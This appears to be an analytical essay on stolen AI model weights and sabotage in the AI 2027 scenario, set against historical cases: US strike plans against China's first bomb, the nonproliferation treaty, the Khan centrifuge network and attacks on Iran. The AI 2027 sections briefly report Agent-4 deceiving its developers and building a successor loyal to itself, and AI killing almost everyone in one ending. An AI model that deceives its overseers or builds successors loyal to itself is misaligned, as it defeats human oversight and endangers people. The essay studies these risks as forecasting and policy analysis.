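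OpenBrain then closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, a similar attempt on the larger Agent-3 would take more than three months. China steals no more weights and has to train its own successors to Agent-2.

### Why the retaliation achieves little

The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. China has been gathering its chips at one site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, and by February the site holds 40 per cent of the country's AI compute. It has also cut its outside network connections and separated its teams from one another. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to use the stolen model.

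In *Security Forecast*, a supplement by one of the co-authors, Dean (2025) estimates each side's research multiplier and the share by which the other side's sabotage reduces it. The table gives his estimates.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's speed relative to DeepCent's | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
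| Slowdown of DeepCent by US sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain by Chinese sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

On these figures, American sabotage makes little difference for most of 2027. Without it, DeepCent's multiplier in August would have been about 11 instead of 10, still far below OpenBrain's 25. China's shortage of compute explains most of the gap.

Dean bases his estimate of sabotage's effect on each side's hacking ability, measured by the longest hacking task its AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a top team of five people would take to do it. Participants in a small workshop poll thought the United States would need an advantage of roughly 23 to 1 to gain an extra month's lead within three months. Dean treats that gain as a slowdown of about a third. In April 2027 his figures are 24 hours for OpenBrain's AI and 10 hours for DeepCent's,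 an advantage of 2.4 to 1. Sabotage slows DeepCent substantially only by December, when the advantage has reached 50 to 1.

The theft probably weakened the retaliatory cyberattack. American defence officials valued Agent-2 above all for its hacking ability, and China now has a copy that it can study and use to help defend its own network.

### When physical strikes come up

In August 2027, with AI doing most of OpenBrain's research, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort if America's lead is in danger. The idea comes up again in October, after safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. If OpenBrain slowed down, America would lose its lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or quickly negotiate a treaty. OpenBrain's managers and their government overseers consider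 both options extreme and unlikely, and nobody launches a strike in either of the story's endings.

According to MAIM, the country that is behind will threaten the leader, but in AI 2027 the leader does most of the sabotage, to protect its advantage. China, which is behind, considers breaking into a data centre to steal another model, or moving against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. It also seeks an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested. In one ending, China considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, which is much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

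### What the theft does to the lead

After the theft, China's lag falls from six months to two, but DeepCent ends up further behind OpenBrain in ability. OpenBrain's six-month lead in 2026, at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2, equalled about 9 to 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Over the two months to August 2027, its multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so its two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

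But OpenBrain's leaders think in calendar months. In October the strongest argument against shutting down Agent-4 is that DeepCent is just two months behind. The committee that oversees the company votes on whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each outcome. If OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If OpenBrain slows down, it loses its lead but finds out that Agent-4 has been deceiving it.

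The theft therefore does most of its harm by making caution look too risky. Sabotage could in principle offset this by slowing the pursuer. In the cautious ending, American sabotage slows DeepCent by about 25 per cent, and later by 40 per cent. Part of the slowdown comes from DeepCent having to test its training data repeatedly for poisoning. The President also forces American companies to pool their chips, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. The pooling seems to matter more than the sabotage, though the two reinforce each other.

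### Which steps rest on evidence

Dean offers some evidence that a state could steal the weights. In a 2024 poll at a security workshop, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. He judges that most leading companies could stop individual professional hackers but not major criminal groups, let alone a superpower. He expects full protection against the best state attackers would take about a year of top-priority government effort. People who attend AI security workshops may worry more than most about theft, but his estimate of current defences doesn't depend on the poll.

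AI 2027 assumes other steps because a story needs definite events. One is the quick discovery of the theft. Ten workshop participants estimated a 47 per cent chance that the American government would find out about such a theft within a month. Dean raised this somewhat for the scenario, in which OpenBrain notices the theft while the transfer is under way. If nobody had noticed, the President could not have retaliated for it in February.

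AI 2027 also has China steal only once. According to a footnote, the security added after February might not stop a billion-dollar Chinese operation, although American intelligence expects to detect one in advance. A second successful theft would have given Agent-3 to DeepCent and perhaps closed most of the gap that opened over the summer.

China also keeps Agent-2 to itself. When Dean wrote, leading Chinese developers were publishing their weights, and he expects that to change as China comes to fear American sabotage. This is a reasonable guess, but the rest of the story depends on it. If DeepCent had released a version of Agent-2, the United States would have had no single project to attack.

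The sabotage percentages are even less reliable. In one footnote, Dean works through an example in which Chinese sabotage lowers OpenBrain's multiplier in August 2027 from 27.78 to 25, a 10 per cent slowdown, but his table gives 3 per cent.

In July 2025 the authors pushed their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding a year and a half later. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A delay would give companies more time to protect their weights, but it may not change the order of events. In Dean's account, companies and governments improve security mainly when models become valuable or after a theft, so slower progress could delay better security as well as the danger.

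### Ten holders instead of two

In the story, only OpenBrain and DeepCent have Agent-2. Suppose that eight other parties also obtain it. In August 2027, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for everyone else. Even if the eight split all of this equally, each would have only a quarter of China's share. China already falls further behind every month for lack of chips, so none of the eight could train a competitive successor alone. Russian spies in the story steal American research secrets but get little use from them, because Russia has no notable AGI project. The race to build stronger models would therefore be much the same with ten holders of Agent-2 as with two, unless several of them pooled their chips.

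Most of the newcomers would also be easier to sabotage than DeepCent. China had been building its protected site for more than six months before the theft. A holder running Agent-2 on ordinary commercial servers would have far weaker defences, and OpenBrain's AI hackers could attack many such targets at once. The American retaliation in the story failed against a well-prepared superpower, so it is weak evidence that attacks on other holders would fail. The United States would have more targets it could hit, but the holder it most feared would still be the hardest to sabotage.

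A terrorist group among the ten would change the story more than the other seven newcomers together. Agent-1 could already substantially help someone design a biological weapon. The government sees a significant chance that terrorists would destroy civilisation if they got the weights of Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model that OpenBrain sells to the public. OpenBrain avoids this by keeping the weights on its own servers, where the model's safeguards hold, and the feared biological attacks never happen. A group with stolen weights could remove the safeguards, and attacks on a Chinese data centre or warships near Taiwan would not affect the group.

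The treaty in the cautious ending would be little help either. America and China agree to replace their chips with new ones that run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. The treaty can work between them even if some old chips are never found, because once most chips on both sides have been replaced, neither government could easily attack the other. But a terrorist group with an old copy of Agent-2 would need only a few of the remaining old chips. By then both governments would have superintelligent systems, which might find the group or protect people against its weapons, but the treaty itself would not stop the group.

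*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, increases the number of developers instead. Several American companies are nearly level, with OpenBrain about a month ahead. China has spies in each of the leading companies and again steals Agent-2. A government that had secured OpenBrain would still have to secure a competitor whose model was only a month older, and one company with weak security could undo the others' efforts to prevent theft.

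### What tabletop exercises add

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies in an imagined crisis. Abecassis cites two exercises against MAIM, Superintelligence Rising and one on AI 2027. In these, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. In his MIRI essay, he describes this as a stable pattern that not even physical strikes had stopped, though he calls his sample limited.

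These games are better evidence of what players choose than of what their choices achieve. If people playing rival governments repeatedly turn to covert sabotage, the situation probably does tempt governments to use it. But a facilitator, the rules or a dice roll usually decides how much damage an attack does, so if the designers believe that data centres recover quickly, sabotage in their game will only cause delays. *AI 2027* also draws on exercises, and Abecassis then used an AI 2027 exercise as evidence, so the agreement between the story and the games should count for less than if they were independent.

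The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. Even if sabotage had failed to halt development in each of 25 independent games, the true rate of halts could still be as high as about 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The difference between 0 and 11 per cent may matter little to a government deciding whether to rely on such an attack, but a great deal to one deciding how well to defend itself.

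The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. They stress that races destabilise the imagined world, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with national ones. The point about cooperation fits the American refusals to negotiate in *AI 2027*, which lead to disaster in one ending and bring China close to war in the other. But the facilitators' impressions are weaker evidence than a count of thefts, attacks and agreements would be.

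*Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains that the game lets decision-makers test their assumptions, which is a more modest aim than prediction. The game suits this purpose well, because an official whose plan depends on destroying a rival's model can learn in an afternoon what happens if the rival has kept a copy elsewhere. In a real crisis, the same official would have months of intelligence reports to argue over, allies to consult and a possible war to answer for. Players face none of this, so they may be quicker than real leaders to order an attack, and perhaps to sign a treaty.

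## China's first atomic bomb: from strike plans to a nonproliferation treaty

In 1963 and 1964, as China prepared to test its first atomic bomb, American officials had to decide whether to attack its nuclear program. They had photographed some of the plants and had bombers that could reach them. They chose not to attack, and in 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty meant to keep other countries from following China. The declassified record only partly supports reading these events as a precedent for AI, with two rivals expecting a dangerous technology to spread, giving up on sabotage and cooperating to contain it.

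### Kennedy's concern and the approach to Moscow

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb programme in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first, but its support began to collapse in 1959, before it had delivered the sample bomb it had promised. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified files, shows how seriously President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese plants, since there were only a couple.

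Bundy later dismissed all this as talk, but the files contain contingency plans for air attacks. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting in June 1963. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants, a passage missing from the State Department's published version.

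In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to put pressure on China, ranging from propaganda through blockade, sabotage and conventional bombing to a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic. He believed that China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, and that an attack by the United States alone could well bring retaliation. He expected much better results if Moscow took part or at least consented.

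The Soviet Union refused to help. When Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO nuclear missile force in which West Germany would have a say. Kennedy was prepared to consider giving up this force in return for Soviet help, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained, and remarked that countries without it shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think he could hardly have discussed an attack on a fellow communist state, despite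 their bitter quarrel.

### How much delay a strike would buy

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed using American transport to send commandos against the plants. Kennedy, whose Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had failed, asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to the site at Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

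After Kennedy's death, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the fullest assessment of a strike. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Johnson (1964) estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation for four or five years at best. American intelligence could not be sure it had found them all, because a plutonium reactor is small enough to be missed in aerial photographs. China would presumably rebuild whatever it lost. Its laboratories looked like any other buildings from the air, and its scientists would survive. After an attack, Beijing might announce that it could still make weapons, to demonstrate "the futility as well as the riskiness" of the attack.

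A single holder that can rebuild poses much the same problem as several holders. By Johnson's estimate, the United States would have had to strike three or four times to keep China from the bomb for 15 years. If each strike had the illustrative 0.8 probability of success used earlier, the chance of all succeeding would be 0.51 for three strikes and 0.41 for four. The real odds would have been worse, because Johnson expected China to build underground and strengthen its air defences after the first attack.

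He also thought that attacking would become harder with time. Once China had a stockpile, an attacker would have to destroy its airfields and missile sites as well, and after a test other governments would increasingly accept it as a nuclear power. Both considerations favoured attacking early, in line with the closing-window argument. Johnson still advised against it, because he had concluded in an earlier study that the bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, since the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In Powell's model, a shift of power that small gives the declining state little reason to fight, even if its chance to do so will soon pass.

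The intelligence behind the plans was poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from finished, but it produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. By April, workers at a third site, Jiuquan, had made the first nuclear components for a bomb. An attack on Baotou and Lanzhou that summer would therefore have come too late to prevent the first test, though the loss of Lanzhou would have delayed later bombs. Similarly, a raid on a data centre after training has finished would come too late to prevent the model from being created.

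### The decision of September 1964

In July 1964, CIA director McCone told President Lyndon Johnson that the agency had observed five nuclear installations in various stages of assembly and operation (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). Bundy, who had stayed on as national security adviser, was still attracted to the use of force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that he had written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, although Burr and Richelson note that he may only have been asking for more analysis.

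On 15 September Bundy, McCone, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed that it would be better to let China test than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open bombing the plants if the United States was already fighting China, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The president approved, and ten days later Bundy sounded out Dobrynin again. The ambassador blamed the Soviet quarrel with China on Mao's megalomania, but he took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower.

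Two days after the decision, a group of planners who seem not to have known of it debated the question over lunch. A memo in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* records the discussion. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon thought his colleagues were judging the bomb by its immediate effects. He asked them to consider how Soviet power had grown in the 15 years since the first Soviet test, and said China could have crude intercontinental missiles in another 15 years. (It test-fired one over its full range in 1980.) He said a limited conventional attack on two key plants would delay China's program by two to five years and might discourage China from rebuilding.

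Robert Johnson replied that China was much less advanced than the Soviet Union had been, and that repeating the attack two or three times would be very difficult. Other opponents of Rowen worried about the spread of preventive strikes as well as the spread of the bomb. If the United States bombed China's plants, they feared, Egypt might feel free to bomb Israel's.

The president's advisers had several reasons for restraint, but they would have considered a strike during a war with China or with Soviet consent. Neither condition would have revealed a hidden reactor or prevented China from training new scientists, so the advisers cannot have thought a strike pointless. Either would have made an attack easier to justify, and Soviet consent would have greatly reduced the risk of a wider war. The advisers thought a few years' delay was not worth the consequences of acting alone. Soviet help might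 have made the delay last longer by making a second attack easier, so futility had some relevance, but it seems to have mattered less than those consequences.

President Johnson also had his own reasons to avoid a strike. He was determined to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China, and he was running for election on a peace platform against a hawkish opponent. Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to judge how much the election influenced him. Moscow's refusal ended the possibility of joint action, but Johnson had already ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone.

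### The test and the Gilpatric Committee

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The day before, CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. When the Atomic Energy Commission examined the debris, it found that the bomb had used uranium, not plutonium as everyone had expected.

The State Department had announced in late September that a test might be near, partly to lessen its impact, and most governments reacted calmly when it came, but Taiwan demanded an attack on China. Intelligence reports from Japan and India suggested that their leaders were considering bombs of their own, and American officials began to speak of nuclear weapons spreading from one Asian country to the next. President Johnson appointed a panel of former officials, led by former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, to recommend ways to stop the spread.

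The panel examined a radical programme that combined possible force against China's plants with a blockade of France's Pacific test sites and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In a paper for the review, George Rathjens of the arms control agency criticised Robert Johnson's study for giving too little weight to how destroying China's plants would discourage other countries from building bombs. The panel's report of January 1965 left out a strike on the plants. It called proliferation a grave threat, urged an international treaty and advised drawing China into arms control. In effect, the panel accepted China as a nuclear power and tried to make it one of the last.

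### The bargain with Moscow

The report did not produce a treaty by itself. President Johnson did not turn it into a major initiative, in part because it raised awkward questions about the multilateral force, which many in the State Department still supported. Moscow objected to the force because it feared German access to nuclear weapons. The plan for the force faded, and by the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had largely agreed on wording that barred nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

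Under the nonproliferation treaty, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear powers. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire the bomb and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. China denounced the treaty and did not join until 1992.

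In 1963 Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, and the high cost of building a bomb.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

Interest in attacking Chinese nuclear sites continued after the treaty. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. American officials had raised the idea of action against China's nuclear program with the Soviets five years earlier. The Nixon administration did not offer its support and publicly expressed concern about a wider war, although Burr and Richelson note the journalist Patrick Tyler's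 argument that Nixon seriously considered giving tacit approval.

Moscow did not attack, and historians still cannot say whether it meant to. Its threat may have helped bring about the meeting of the Soviet and Chinese premiers in September and the border talks that opened the following month. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so an attack would have carried some risk of nuclear retaliation. The two countries were quarrelling over territory and leadership of the communist world, and the nonproliferation treaty did nothing to settle either dispute. Governments attacked nuclear programmes in several other countries after the treaty came into force.

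### Whether expected spread produced the cooperation

Before China's first atomic test, American interest in an attack grew as officials came to expect more nuclear powers. If the prospect of spread pushes rivals from strikes towards cooperation, that interest should have fallen. Robert Johnson, who opposed a strike, considered the danger of proliferation the best argument for one, because destroying China's plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might also hold back Japan. He answered that a strike would not stop countries such as Israel, which had their own reasons to build one.

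The people who proposed strikes and treaties thought the two could be pursued together. Nonproliferation talks were under way by August 1962, two years before the decision not to attack. In 1963 a Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drew up a plan that began with the Soviet Union trying to persuade China and ended with joint air strikes. Walt Rostow, the head of the State Department's planning staff, argued at the lunch in September 1964 that a big arms control agreement would create the best atmosphere for an attack.

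Some officials wanted to respond to the spread of nuclear weapons by helping more countries get them. In 1961 Rostow's predecessor, George McGhee, had suggested helping India test a bomb so that a non-communist country would do so before China. Rusk blocked the idea, calling it a "jungle path" with no exit. Yet after the Chinese test he encouraged secret studies of a stock of nuclear weapons that India could draw on in a confrontation with China.

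After the test, officials could no longer hope to solve the whole problem by stopping one country, and they needed a rule for many. The superpowers also found it much easier to agree on restraining countries that did not yet have the bomb than on stopping one that was about to get it. A joint attack would have required Moscow to turn on a communist state, whereas the treaty mostly bound other countries and let both superpowers keep their arsenals. The case therefore supports a modest version of the inference. The expected spread of nuclear weapons gave the two rivals a common interest, but they could act on it only after the Americans had dropped the plan that most worried Moscow, and their agreement came too late to stop China.

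### Where the parallel with model weights fails

A country that steals a bomb design still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants and years of work. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test. In those ten years, other governments could offer India protection, put pressure on it or try to cut off its supplies. A thief who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run them faces no such delay.

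The treaty rests on this difference, because inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium at declared plants, and a country that diverts some must hide physical material. Even so, intelligence about large plants can be badly wrong, as the mistakes over Baotou and Lanzhou show. Weights are much harder for inspectors to track because they are so easy to copy. The treaty's cut-off date of January 1967 worked because nuclear tests are hard to hide, so everyone knew which countries had already tested a weapon. A list of who holds a stolen model could be out of date before countries signed a treaty based on it.

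The treaty was also an agreement between governments. Even a government that refused to sign, as India's did, had a territory and a foreign ministry, and other states could reward or punish it. A criminal group holding model weights has no reason to accept inspections and would gain nothing from the bargain that persuaded most countries without the bomb to accept them.

The nonproliferation treaty is a better precedent for limiting the building of new models than the use of stolen ones. Inspectors might monitor the data centres that train frontier models as they monitor enrichment plants, which also have peaceful uses. A similar treaty could therefore limit how many states build a successor to a stolen model. But to keep the original dangerous model from spreading, governments would have to agree before its weights escaped, whereas the negotiators of 1968 still had time to act after five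 countries had tested the bomb.

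## Stolen centrifuge designs: the Khan network and attacks on Iran's nuclear programme

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, four years after the nonproliferation treaty came into force. That September Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to his prime minister and offered his services. Khan later copied closely guarded European centrifuge designs, reproduced the technology in Pakistan and sold it abroad. Iran was one of his customers, and its nuclear programme has since been attacked with a computer worm and in two bombing campaigns. The case includes every stage of the futility argument: a technology was stolen, the thief let its copy spread, and states tried to destroy what a later holder had built.

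Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. Each machine separates only a little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them.

### What Khan took

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited Urenco's Almelo plant within a week, without clearance but with his employer's consent. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, which he was supposed to translate into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly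 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

His employers had made this easy. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes how FDO gave Khan secret documents although he was cleared only for a lower level, and let him take papers home, where his wife helped to translate them. He also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. The file contains no sign that he came to the Netherlands as a spy. India's test may have prompted him to start spying, in which case no background check in 1972 would have caught him.

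Governments took years to grasp what had happened. FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975, but he kept travelling to the Netherlands until the seriousness of the breach became clear in 1979. In January 1980 a member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain (Hansard, 1980). A secret Dutch inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. According to the version the government published, investigators had no conclusive proof that he had deliberately taken secrets.

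Laufer adds that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. They then missed his change from buyer to seller. In the mid-1980s he was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, but Western agencies still thought he was working only on Pakistan's own bomb.

### How the designs spread

Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return. The list of suppliers probably mattered as much as the blueprints, since Pakistan bought many components from the companies that served Urenco. In an American cable published by the National Security Archive, diplomats ask the Dutch to help stop these purchases. The United States also cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan as an ally and did not press the matter.

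When Khan's laboratory moved to a faster centrifuge, the P-2, he had surplus parts for the older P-1, which he then sold. The table shows where the technology went, using Laufer's chronology of the transfers.

| Recipient | What it received | How other states responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Copied designs and a supplier list, 1975 | Cut-off of American aid, soon relaxed; attempts to block purchases | Tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
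| Iran | Reportedly over 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies by 1995 | Sanctions, a computer worm, air strikes | Known enrichment plants out of action, much material unaccounted for |
| Libya | Centrifuges, uranium gas and bomb blueprints, 1997 to 2003 | Interception of a shipment; negotiations | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | Probably centrifuges and drawings, from about 1997 | Interception of aluminium tubing in 2003 | Has nuclear weapons |

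Khan also seems to have offered a bomb design to Iraq in 1990. The Iraqis suspected a trap and declined.

The blueprints that Libya received reportedly had Chinese notes in the margins. Khan had acquired plans for a bomb that China tested in 1966, so a design from the Chinese nuclear programme that Kennedy's officials had wanted to bomb seems to have reached Libya through Pakistan.

Pakistan had as much reason to keep its centrifuge technology to itself as a government with a stolen AI model would have, yet the technology reached at least two other countries. The Pakistani government says that Khan acted alone. Military officers travelled with him to North Korea, which suggests that parts of the state may have known. Either way, the Dutch had no influence over how Pakistan guarded the stolen technology. However, onward sales began more than ten years after the theft, and each buyer needed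 far more than a digital file, which is the form a stolen AI model would take.

Libya's experience shows how much more than designs a country needs to enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya turned down Khan's 1984 offer of centrifuge technology because it thought it lacked the scientific and industrial capacity to use it. Libya later tried to buy that capacity too. In 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, about a million components. Although it reportedly paid Khan's network more than $100 million, it never got an enrichment plant running.

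### Breaking up the network

In October 2003 American and British intelligence agents learned that a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With the help of the German government and the ship's owner, they had it diverted to a port in southern Italy. Officials there found components, not listed on the ship's manifest, for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and President Musharraf pardoned him.

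The seizure hastened Libya's decision, but Libya also wanted relief from sanctions and was already in secret talks. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reports that the talks were six months old but that Muammar Gaddafi had not yet set a date for foreign experts to visit his weapons sites. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* argues that the seizure strengthened the Western negotiators' position by showing Gaddafi how much they knew without revealing all their sources.

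American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush had launched in May 2003. Its members agree to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of materials for weapons of mass destruction. Wade Boese challenged that account in the Arms Control Association's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. Members rarely publicise their interceptions, so outsiders can't tell how much the initiative has achieved, and it may not have been responsible for the best-known success attributed to it.

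In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to non-state actors and to control exports of related materials. Khan's network had exploited gaps between national laws. A Malaysian company made thousands of its centrifuge parts and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The resolution requires every government to look for such orders, though their ability to do so varies greatly.

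The seizure also exposed other parts of the network and led to a raid in South Africa, where investigators found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. In 2007 the proliferation analyst Mark Fitzpatrick judged that none of the 40 known associates was still in the trade, though some might be lying low. The seizure missed another container of P-2 parts, which stayed on the *BBC China* and arrived in Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

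Investigators had even less control over the designs, because customs officers who can search a ship for aluminium tubes cannot find every copy of a file. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination", according to The Independent. Some of this information concerned the design of nuclear weapons.

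### Stuxnet

The centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, were copies of Khan's P-1. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, began to damage them.

Copying the design had also spread its weaknesses. *The New York Times* reported that the United States prepared the attack using P-1 centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. A stolen AI model would present a similar opportunity. Every copy starts with the same flaws, and the original developer can search its own copy for them, although a holder who retrains the model may remove some.

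The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. In December 2010 it compared the IAEA's successive counts of centrifuges at Natanz and concluded that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. The inspectors saw how many machines were in place but not why Iran had removed some. P-1 centrifuges often break down without sabotage, so the link to the worm is an inference, though a strong one.

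Officials and experts disagree about how much time this gained. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts, some of them in the government, were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of harm circumstantial. She pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during that period and suggested that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then repair.

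Much of the disagreement is about what Iran would have done otherwise. If Iran could install 200 centrifuges a month, it would need only five months to replace 1,000. An estimate of two years can be right only if the worm also slowed the installation of new machines, perhaps because engineers no longer trusted their equipment. That is plausible, but centrifuge counts cannot confirm it.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the major powers. It also let the IAEA track Iran's centrifuges and their parts, which sabotage had never made possible. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, the agreement collapsed, and the IAEA lost track of the centrifuges.

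### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the inspection never took place. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

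Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, although it found the amount and level of enrichment seriously concerning. The attack therefore fits Debs and Monteiro's view that uncertainty about a rising state's activities helps make preventive war attractive.

The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the underground plants there and at Fordow. Observers widely believe neither underground plant works, and even Israel does not claim Iran is enriching uranium now. The tunnels at Isfahan, where diplomats believe the new plant is, appear largely undamaged.

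The fate of the uranium is much less clear. When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. By the standard measure, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so a small number of centrifuges could do the rest. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the agency believed that slightly more than 200 kilograms remained at Isfahan, with some also at Natanz. By the IAEA's rule for how much uranium a weapon needs, 200 kilograms would be enough for four.

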